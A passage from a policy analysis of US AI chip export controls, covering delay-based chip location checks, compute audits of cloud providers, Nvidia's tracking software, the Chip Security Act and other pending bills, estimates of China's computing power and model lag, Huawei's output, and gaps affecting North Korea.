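The cost is low compared with what the chips are worth. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware, the basic software built into the chip, would cost less than $1 million to develop, and that the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. IAPS had earlier estimated a total cost below $1 million for several years. The top annual estimate of $12.5 million equals the price of about 42 of the $300,000 servers in the earlier examples. Chipmakers would update the chips and run the landmarks, and BIS could ask exporters or owners to start a check.

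In 2026, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the costs and benefits of methods for locating chips and found delay-based checks more cost-effective than inspections. It recommends combining these checks with a small number of physical inspections. That seems the best use of both, since delay-based checks can cover every connected chip cheaply, and an inspector can then find out why one has stopped responding.

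### Audits of computing capacity

Location checks cannot tell BIS who is using a chip, so Avellar and Grunewald also propose auditing how much computing cloud providers sell to each customer. The provider gathers its billing records and the logs of which machines it allocated to whom. It then calculates, for each customer,

operations = peak operations per second × share of the peak reached × seconds of use × number of chips

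A customer that rented 750 H100s for six months would be just under the limit in BIS's rule on rented computing. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the chips would perform about 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of the 10²⁶ at which the rescinded control on model weights would have applied. The provider would report such totals twice a year to BIS or an auditor, who would compare them with the bills.

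Avellar and Grunewald wrote before the November 2026 rule and had in mind a future limit on the total computing a customer receives. The same allocation logs could show whether a customer stayed under the current limit.

Providers already collect most of the data for billing, so the extra cost should be modest for a large company. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates such records as usable now. It also describes software that distinguishes AI training from other work by its power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy in tests. Nobody has systematically tested whether the software would work against a customer who disguised the job.

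The audit fails if a customer splits its work among several providers, so that each sees only part of it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share warning signs, as American banks do to detect fraud. The audit also fails if the provider falsifies its logs or the customer gives a false name. For example, an auditor can confirm that a company in Singapore used 600 H100s without learning that someone in Beijing controls it.

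### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia already has software that does part of this. In December 2025, Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* carried a Reuters report that Nvidia had privately demonstrated a way to estimate which country a chip is in from how long it takes to reply to Nvidia's servers. Nvidia made the product, called Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026.

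Nvidia's monitoring software is mainly meant to help companies manage large numbers of chips. A small program, which the customer installs on each server, sends data such as temperature, faults and workload to Nvidia's cloud service (NVIDIA, 2026). Nvidia has published the program's source code so that customers can see what it collects. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software cannot disable a chip, and that a smuggler can decline to install it because it is optional.

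Nvidia has since made the software less optional. By November 2026, it reportedly required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted official partner status, which brings better access to scarce chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* also reports that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI to use the software so that they could show BIS which chips they had and where. It also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery.

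The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is fewer than the roughly 136,000 that Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported by the end of 2025. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for companies that fail to comply or a date by which they must start.

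Nvidia's software runs on Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, and on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. But TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only on the two newer generations. If so, it offers less certainty about the H200, the best Nvidia chip that the US government lets Chinese companies buy. This may be fixable, because researchers have already demonstrated a basic delay-based check on H100s.

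### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make location checks compulsory. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led a House version. The bill would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify the location of exported chips and computers classified under 3A090 and 4A090. Companies would also have to report credible evidence of diversion. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the department would also have to study further safeguards.

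The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The chip bill was not yet law. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had discussed the chip bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them by early November.

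The bill does not require a particular technology. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, says that companies could use inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chip. The Commerce Department's choice among these will matter a great deal, because sworn statements would add little when smugglers already sign false papers about where chips will go.

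The American chip industry's main association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 as untested and possibly unworkable. Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply, but they put nothing in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed this. The company now tells foreign customers to use delay-based software for much the same purpose, which weakens the objection. Trade associations also want companies to prove the technology at global scale before any mandate. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that nobody can do so while the industry opposes deploying it. Starting the requirement with the newest chips in a few countries would address both sides' concerns.

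China has raised the main security objection. In the summer of 2025, after American lawmakers had called for tracking, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over claims that its chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia denies that its chips have backdoors. Software experts told Reuters that a location check need not weaken a chip's security, and the bill would let the government learn where a chip is but not turn it off. Buyers may still worry about the stricter law that Foster plans to propose in 2027, under which an advanced chip would have to verify a licence before it could connect. A foreign government has good reason to fear a chip that Washington could refuse to license, and this might push some buyers towards Chinese suppliers.

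The privacy objection is weaker for location than for other data. A reading accurate to a few hundred kilometres reveals no more than the customer told the seller when ordering the chip. Nvidia's software collects much more, including how heavily each chip is used, which might be useful to a competitor. BIS could reduce the risk by asking only for the signed reply and its timing. For secure sites with no internet connection, the CAIS Action Fund suggests periodic on-site audits, which the bill would also allow.

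The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that the bill could create new compliance costs for Nvidia. The estimates for landmarks and firmware suggest that these would be small for a company of its size. Nvidia has also argued that the diversion found so far is insignificant compared with the computing power China already has. The Super Micro indictment suggests otherwise, and location checks would help show whether such cases are rare.

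### BIS's resources and private auditors

BIS would have to act on the results of verification, but it has a small budget and outdated technology. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year, which would have to cover licensing and enforcement for all dual-use goods. Avellar and Grunewald do not expect even the full amount to close the gap in resources.

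They therefore propose that BIS accredit private auditors, a system that does not yet exist. The auditors could visit data centres, review how exporters had checked their customers, and compare a customer's declared use of its chips with its business records. They would file standard reports on a BIS website. Software would match the reports against licences and shipment records, and BIS officials would look at the riskiest cases.

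Auditors with local staff could cover more sites than BIS, and they would be better placed than a salesperson to report a problem. But if the companies they inspect also choose and pay them, auditors may lose clients if they find too many problems. BIS could limit this conflict of interest by assigning auditors itself, repeating some of their inspections without notice and withdrawing accreditation from any that missed obvious fraud.

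An auditor has no power to enter a foreign building without the owner's agreement. Sellers can require access in a contract, and BIS can make it a condition of a licence. This should work for a data centre in Malaysia that wants more chips. It would be less reliable in China, where the government could stop an auditor from working for BIS, whatever the contract said.

### What would help against North Korea

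The location methods are almost useless for the chips that North Korean scientists have named in their papers. The P100 and the RTX 2070 predate the security features that let a modern chip prove its identity, and Fleet Intelligence does not support them. Both fall below the 3A090 thresholds, so the Chip Security Act would not cover them. BIS has no list of their owners, so it cannot select chips for return, and American inspectors cannot visit Pyongyang.

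The Foundation for American Innovation, another supporter of the act, cites growing evidence that advanced American chips are reaching North Korea, among other countries. There is very little public evidence of chips reaching North Korea. If an H100 did arrive there, its owner would have no reason to connect it to the internet, so a delay-based check could at most show that it had stopped responding. BIS would know that the chip was missing, but not where it was. If the chip did connect, the delay measured from a landmark could not distinguish the Chinese city of Dandong from Sinuiju, the North Korean city across the river.

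Random sampling would also probably miss such a small theft. If eight chips were stolen from a batch of 13,600, roughly the size of the alleged Super Micro shipments in spring 2025, 20 return requests would have about a 1% chance of selecting any of them. A mandatory delay check on every chip would work better, because all eight would stop responding and the last registered owner would have to explain why.

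North Korea could also rent chips through a front company, as in the earlier example of eight H100s in Japan. A location check would find the chips where they should be. An audit of computing capacity would probably not cover the customer, since Avellar and Grunewald would apply such audits only above a threshold. They acknowledge that some of the most dangerous uses may not need exceptionally large amounts of computing.

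Customer checks are the most useful of the ten methods here because they cover who owns a company and who pays its bills. They would work best if providers ran basic checks on everyone who rents advanced chips and saved the expensive ones for customers with warning signs. An auditor could test a provider by posing as a new company with a false director and trying to rent a single server.

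## What the controls have achieved and which changes are proposed

By most estimates, China has far less computing power than the United States, yet its best models are only months behind. Both facts matter in judging the controls, but neither is enough on its own to establish whether the controls work.

### China's computing power and where it comes from

Researchers usually express a country's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed. The Institute for Progress estimated China's stock at 4.6 million for 2026 and forecast 8.8 million for 2027, according to the Russian site ServerNews. About a million of the 4.6 million were chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. The institute expected rentals to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but the November rule on remote access now makes that look doubtful.

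Other estimates are lower. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one analyst counted chips and reached 2.7 million, while a colleague added up the computing that China's AI services seem to need and got 2.8 million. They worked independently, though the second analyst admits that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out. *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*, from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, gives an industry forecast of 2,576.5 exaflops for the year. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 2.6 million H100s. With growth of almost 90% a year, two careful estimates made months apart could easily differ by a million.

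The research group Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself.

China obtained much of its computing power through the gaps described earlier. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites the Institute for Progress, which says that chips rented abroad provide nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. Together that would be about 2 million H100-equivalents. The controls therefore restricted China's supply much less than the rules on paper suggest, although most of the renting was probably lawful until November.

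### How far behind the models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before a given date a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 3 December the lag was 93 days. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

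Those figures come from a single index and leave out unreleased models. Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The Institute for Progress estimated about six and a half months. All three sources put the gap at well under a year, and the two that track it over time show it shrinking while the controls were in force.

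### The first effects of losing rented chips

Chinese companies began reporting trouble within days of the November rule. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said its shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years and that it would train more of its models on chips from its own subsidiary. Hindustan Times reports that both companies are believed to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips and that both have other income. Smaller laboratories such as Moonshot and Z.ai have neither, and they need new models to attract investors.

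Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report that The Business Times carried, that the rule could delay the release until 2027 and that American companies' safeguards against distillation had already helped delay it. Z.ai instead released a model with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that losing distillation delays updates to existing models, because it supplies examples for the later stages of training. He says losing rented chips mostly affects the long first stage of training, and therefore the next generation of models.

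Companies that build products on existing models have hardly noticed the controls. Jia Zijian, who founded an education company, told AFP that few such companies train models, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

### Chips made in China

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. That sounds close to Nvidia's 5.9 million, but the chips are much weaker. Huawei's output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million:

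880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%

The main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. About 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China, according to Epoch AI. CXMT, the Chinese company with the best chance of filling the gap, can use just a fifth of the high-bandwidth memory it makes in one recent generation, according to Hindustan Times. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone.

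These estimates rest on other estimates, and they compare what each company makes in a year, not the chips China has. They also use theoretical performance. The gap in practice is probably wider, because Huawei's software is less mature and gets less work out of each chip.

### What would have happened without the controls

Estimates of the controls' effect usually start from the gap in computing power, because nobody can observe how China would have done if it could buy any chip it wanted. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) summarises one such estimate by the Institute for Progress. The institute estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, which would normally imply a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about half that, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation.

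The controls should not be credited with all 13 months, or even with the six and a half that remain, because American companies also have far more money. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five largest American cloud companies would invest $764 billion in 2026, against $102 billion for China's main technology groups. Spending seven and a half times as much would give the American companies far more computing power even without controls. But Chinese companies may be spending less partly because they cannot buy the best chips, so the effects of funding and export controls are hard to separate. The share attributed to distillation is also uncertain. Moonshot says that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture.

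The controls also changed so often that their effect is hard to isolate. After October 2022 Nvidia sold China slightly slower chips that BIS itself considered "nearly comparable" for training, as The Republic of Agora (2025) recounts, so the first round had little effect until BIS revised it a year later. In 2026 Beijing was often the main obstacle to buying an H200. China's current shortage is therefore partly due to its own government's choice, which it might not have made if Washington had never restricted chips.

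The November rule may give better evidence, because it affects some laboratories more than others. Technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend heavily on Nvidia chips overseas, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei to adapt their systems to its chips. If Moonshot and Alibaba fall behind Z.ai and DeepSeek during 2027, the rule is a likely cause. So far the evidence is unclear, because Z.ai is the one that has missed a deadline.

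Whether the controls have succeeded also depends on their aim. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States should be, and finding that nobody had a clear answer. The controls have failed if they were meant to keep China from building strong models, but they have probably made those models somewhat later and more expensive. Nobody can say with confidence how many months the delay has been.

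### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Critics say the controls give China a reason to build what it would otherwise buy. A former congressman makes this case in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) with the example of a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts and advertising them that way, and the American industry lost customers. He sees the same thing starting with chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

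Tang and Tran add that American controls may use up their own leverage. The controls have force because China depends on American technology, but each new condition gives China another reason to end that dependence.

The counterargument is that China would pursue self-reliance anyway. When Washington moved to allow H200 sales in January 2026, Beijing reportedly made some companies buy a quota of domestic chips in return for permission to import. Tang and Tran conclude that the sales had not visibly changed China's plans. Pursuing self-reliance also does not guarantee achieving it. Chinese foundries cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and Epoch AI expects China's own versions only after 2030. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues on similar grounds that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay.

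The satellite comparison is imperfect here because other Western manufacturers could already build good satellites, while no company outside the controls can sell China a substitute for the machines and memory it lacks. The comparison fits chipmaking equipment better, because for years Dutch and Japanese companies could sell China equipment that American companies could not.

Both sides may be right over different periods. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, and China to become less vulnerable to outside restrictions later. Triolo thinks it will become clear in 2027 whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. Much depends on whether the United States makes use of the delay, and on how well the controls on equipment and memory hold, since they affect the length of the delay more than the chip controls do.

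### What North Korea's old chips show

There is far less evidence on North Korea. Its scientists have named three American chips, all from 2016 to 2018, and Hyuk Kim counted 161 papers that they wrote or co-wrote. This does not establish that the embargo has kept them about eight years behind.

If at least some of the chips were in the country, the controls did little to keep out consumer goods, because each chip would have needed a licence that BIS would have refused. The chips' age is a weaker guide to the country's best hardware than it seems, because published papers probably leave that hardware out.

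There is also no baseline from before the controls. The American licence requirement for nearly all goods dates from 2007, long before anyone trained large language models. Hyuk Kim's count of joint papers begins in 2017, just after the Security Council told states to suspend scientific cooperation, so it cannot show whether that decision reduced their number. A researcher could check this fairly easily by running the same search on the years before 2017.

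Poverty, unreliable electricity and closed networks could also explain the old hardware, though lack of money cannot fully explain it. North Korean hackers stole $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, enough to buy 5,500 servers at $300,000 each. The regime has other uses for the money and loses some of it to laundering, but no public evidence shows that it has bought even one such server. The embargo may make large purchases difficult and small ones easy. The government may also not want a large data centre, or may have hidden one.

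ChangHee Kim, the trade compliance specialist who wrote on access and compute, cautions that limits on computing are a weaker guide to AI capability where a system has a narrow purpose or skilled people are the scarce resource. He was not writing about North Korea, but both conditions seem to apply there, so a few good engineers with an open model could matter more than another hundred chips.

### The proposals compared

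The proposals below address different failures, and a measure that slows Moonshot may do nothing about a front company renting one server.

| Proposal | Gap it would close | Who proposes it | Help needed from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | A president can decide alone to sell China better chips | Members of both parties in Congress | None |
| Match Act | Dutch and Japanese companies can service machines that American companies cannot | Members of both parties in Congress | None, but China could retaliate |
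| Faster Entity List decisions and penalties for foreign intermediaries | Resellers reopen under new names | Inference from the smuggling cases | None to list a company; a lot to arrest anyone in China |
| Common rules among chip-making states | Buyers turn to the country with the weakest rules | Researchers, for chipmaking equipment | None |
| Stronger monitoring of North Korea | No UN body investigates, and nobody tracks AI hardware regularly | Eleven governments; the AI part is an inference | A great deal |
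| Screening every renter of advanced chips | Small customers fall below the computing threshold | Inference from the evidence | Some, mainly company records |

### The defence bill

Congress is close to passing the first two, together with the Chip Security Act on location checks. Eastland reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman who had to consent, agreed in early December to put all three in the annual defence bill. They could still be removed from the bill. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got Congress to drop a measure that would have given American customers first claim on its chips.

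The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips, such as the B200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also has provisions against remote access, some of which the White House added, according to The Korea Times. Under the version that a House committee approved in January by 42 votes to 2, sales of chips above a set level of performance would need a licence, and sales above a higher level would be banned. That version also let Congress block a licence by joint resolution, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). This power is limited because a president can veto a joint resolution.

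The act would cost Nvidia little at first, since the company already tells investors to expect no revenue from China. The strongest objection came from David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, who endorsed the complaint that it would limit the president's freedom in dealing with Beijing. That limit is a real drawback if chips are something to bargain with, but it is also what the sponsors want. President Trump has said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwell chips, so for now the act would mainly prevent him from changing his mind.

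The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. American toolmakers cannot service their equipment in China's advanced chip plants, but the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies do so, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. The bill would give allies 150 days to adopt matching rules. If they didn't, Washington would extend the foreign direct product rule to their companies' machines.

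Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes an earlier text that banned the sale of one important type of lithography machine anywhere in China. That text also named five companies, including Huawei, the foundry SMIC and the memory maker CXMT, whose plants would face a presumption of denial. In the final negotiations, Congress softened the servicing provision so that foreign toolmakers would need American permission rather than face an outright ban.

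If Epoch AI is right that memory and lithography hold Huawei back, this bill would do more over the long run than another limit on finished chips. Allies would bear most of the cost. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced lithography machines, expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The main objection is that forcing allied governments to comply gives them a strong reason to look for ways around the rule, and gives their companies a reason to remove American parts from their products. The bill does not depend on China's cooperation, but it would help if China did not retaliate. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's anger at the three bills in July, and China's suspended rules on rare earths show how it might respond.

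### Intermediaries

The smuggling cases suggest that BIS needs to add companies to the Entity List faster, though no member of Congress or researcher cited here has specifically proposed this. A small reseller can close and reopen within weeks. BIS normally decides on each subsidiary or affiliate separately, which gives a network time to move its business. The Match Act would automatically cover the affiliates of the companies it names. BIS could apply the same idea to smugglers by provisionally listing any company that shares owners, managers or premises with a listed one, then hearing its objections within a fixed time.

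Penalties would need to reach people who never enter the United States. The Treasury can already cut off foreign banks that knowingly handle significant North Korean trade, and Washington could threaten the same penalty against banks that finance chip smuggling. Brokers would find a bank harder to replace than a shell company, which costs very little to set up.

BIS would need more investigators, and it would make mistakes. An honest trader in Penang who shares an office address with a smuggler could lose every American supplier overnight. That risk is the best argument against listing companies first and hearing the evidence later. There is also a diplomatic drawback. BIS suspended its rule on companies owned by listed organisations in November 2025, the same month in which China suspended its rare-earth rules. The United States can list a company without Beijing's cooperation, but it would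 need that cooperation to have the owner arrested in Shenzhen, and Beijing regards such American measures as illegitimate.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement and its alternatives

The Wassenaar Arrangement has kept shared lists of dual-use goods and weapons since 1996. It would be the natural place to agree on common chip rules, but members add items to the lists only by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, can block any new entry. The 42 members also include the United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, but not China or Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. Each government decides for itself whether to grant a licence for a listed item. Under the arrangement's stricter Cold War predecessor, CoCom, one member could veto another's sale.

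Alternatively, a smaller group of the states that make chips, memory and chipmaking machines could adopt the same thresholds in their own laws without Russia's consent. A report carried by The Republic of Agora (2024) found that toolmakers in other countries had used America's unilateral controls to win Chinese customers. It advised Washington to hold back on further unilateral controls on equipment and to offer allies incentives to build joint ones. The Match Act relies on a deadline and a threat instead. Allies would probably enforce rules more willingly if they were offered incentives, but that approach takes longer, and China is buying machines in the meantime.

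ChangHee Kim goes further in his proposals for the United States and South Korea, suggesting a compute quota. This would limit the total computing that a country, organisation or project may use over a period, with higher limits for allies. Unlike the November threshold, a quota would take account of how long a customer uses its chips. Providers would have to keep and share detailed records of use, and companies may object that these records reveal what they are working on.

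A small group limited to countries that make leading AI chips would exclude Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, through which the chips travel. This is a serious flaw whichever method the group chooses. The group could admit these countries as associates, offering them easier licensing in exchange for permit rules and shared customs data.

### Watching North Korea

The eleven governments in the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team want the Security Council to restore the Panel of Experts, but Russia can veto this. The evidence suggests that the team could cover AI in the meantime, though it has not announced plans to do so. It could survey North Korean papers every year, as Kim Min-jung has done twice, and ask Ukraine and others who recover North Korean weapons to record the serial numbers of any AI chips in them. It could also publish the chip models it finds, so that sellers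 near the border know what to look for.

A few analysts could do most of this, so it would be the cheapest proposal here. But publishing the findings could alert North Korean scientists that foreigners collect the names of their processors. The scientists could then stop printing those names, and the best public source would be lost. The team could share some findings only among its members, but then sellers could not use them.

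This proposal depends on China more than any other does, because the traders, brokers and most of North Korea's overseas programmers are on Chinese territory, and only Chinese customs officers can say what crosses the bridge at Dandong. China could share its seizure records without accepting any American rule, since the UN resolutions it voted for already require the inspections. It has little reason to share those records with a team of American allies, which is another argument for restoring the UN panel.

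### Screening below the threshold

The November rule does not stop a North Korean front company from renting eight H100s, because its threshold of 12 million TPP is about 95 times higher. Even a tenfold cut would not solve this, since the new threshold would still equal about 75 H100s. Members of a working group that Tang and Tran describe thought a cut of that size might be needed to catch customers who split their work among providers.

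The evidence on North Korea suggests that a duty to check identity would have to cover every customer who rents an advanced chip, whatever the amount. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) has called for stricter checks on the identity and ownership of companies that rent such chips, according to ServerNews. BIS could make the checks a condition of exporting chips to data centres abroad, which the working group considered "quite doable". It would probably need the Remote Access Security Act to require them at data centres in the United States.

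Providers would have to pay for a check on each new customer, though most are law-abiding students, start-ups and researchers. Privacy is the most serious objection. Tang and Tran warn that to spot customers who spread their work over several accounts, providers must compare payments, access times and patterns of use, and that this monitoring mostly affects lawful users. A narrower duty would avoid much of the problem. Providers would confirm who owns the customer company and who pays, keep the record for a fixed period, and look at usage only after a specific warning sign.

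Some North Koreans would still get through with stolen identities, and the duty would not cover older chips such as the P100, which are good enough for much of the research their scientists publish. China could help by confirming who owns a company registered in Shenyang or Dandong. Without that help, a provider can still refuse any customer whose owner it cannot identify.
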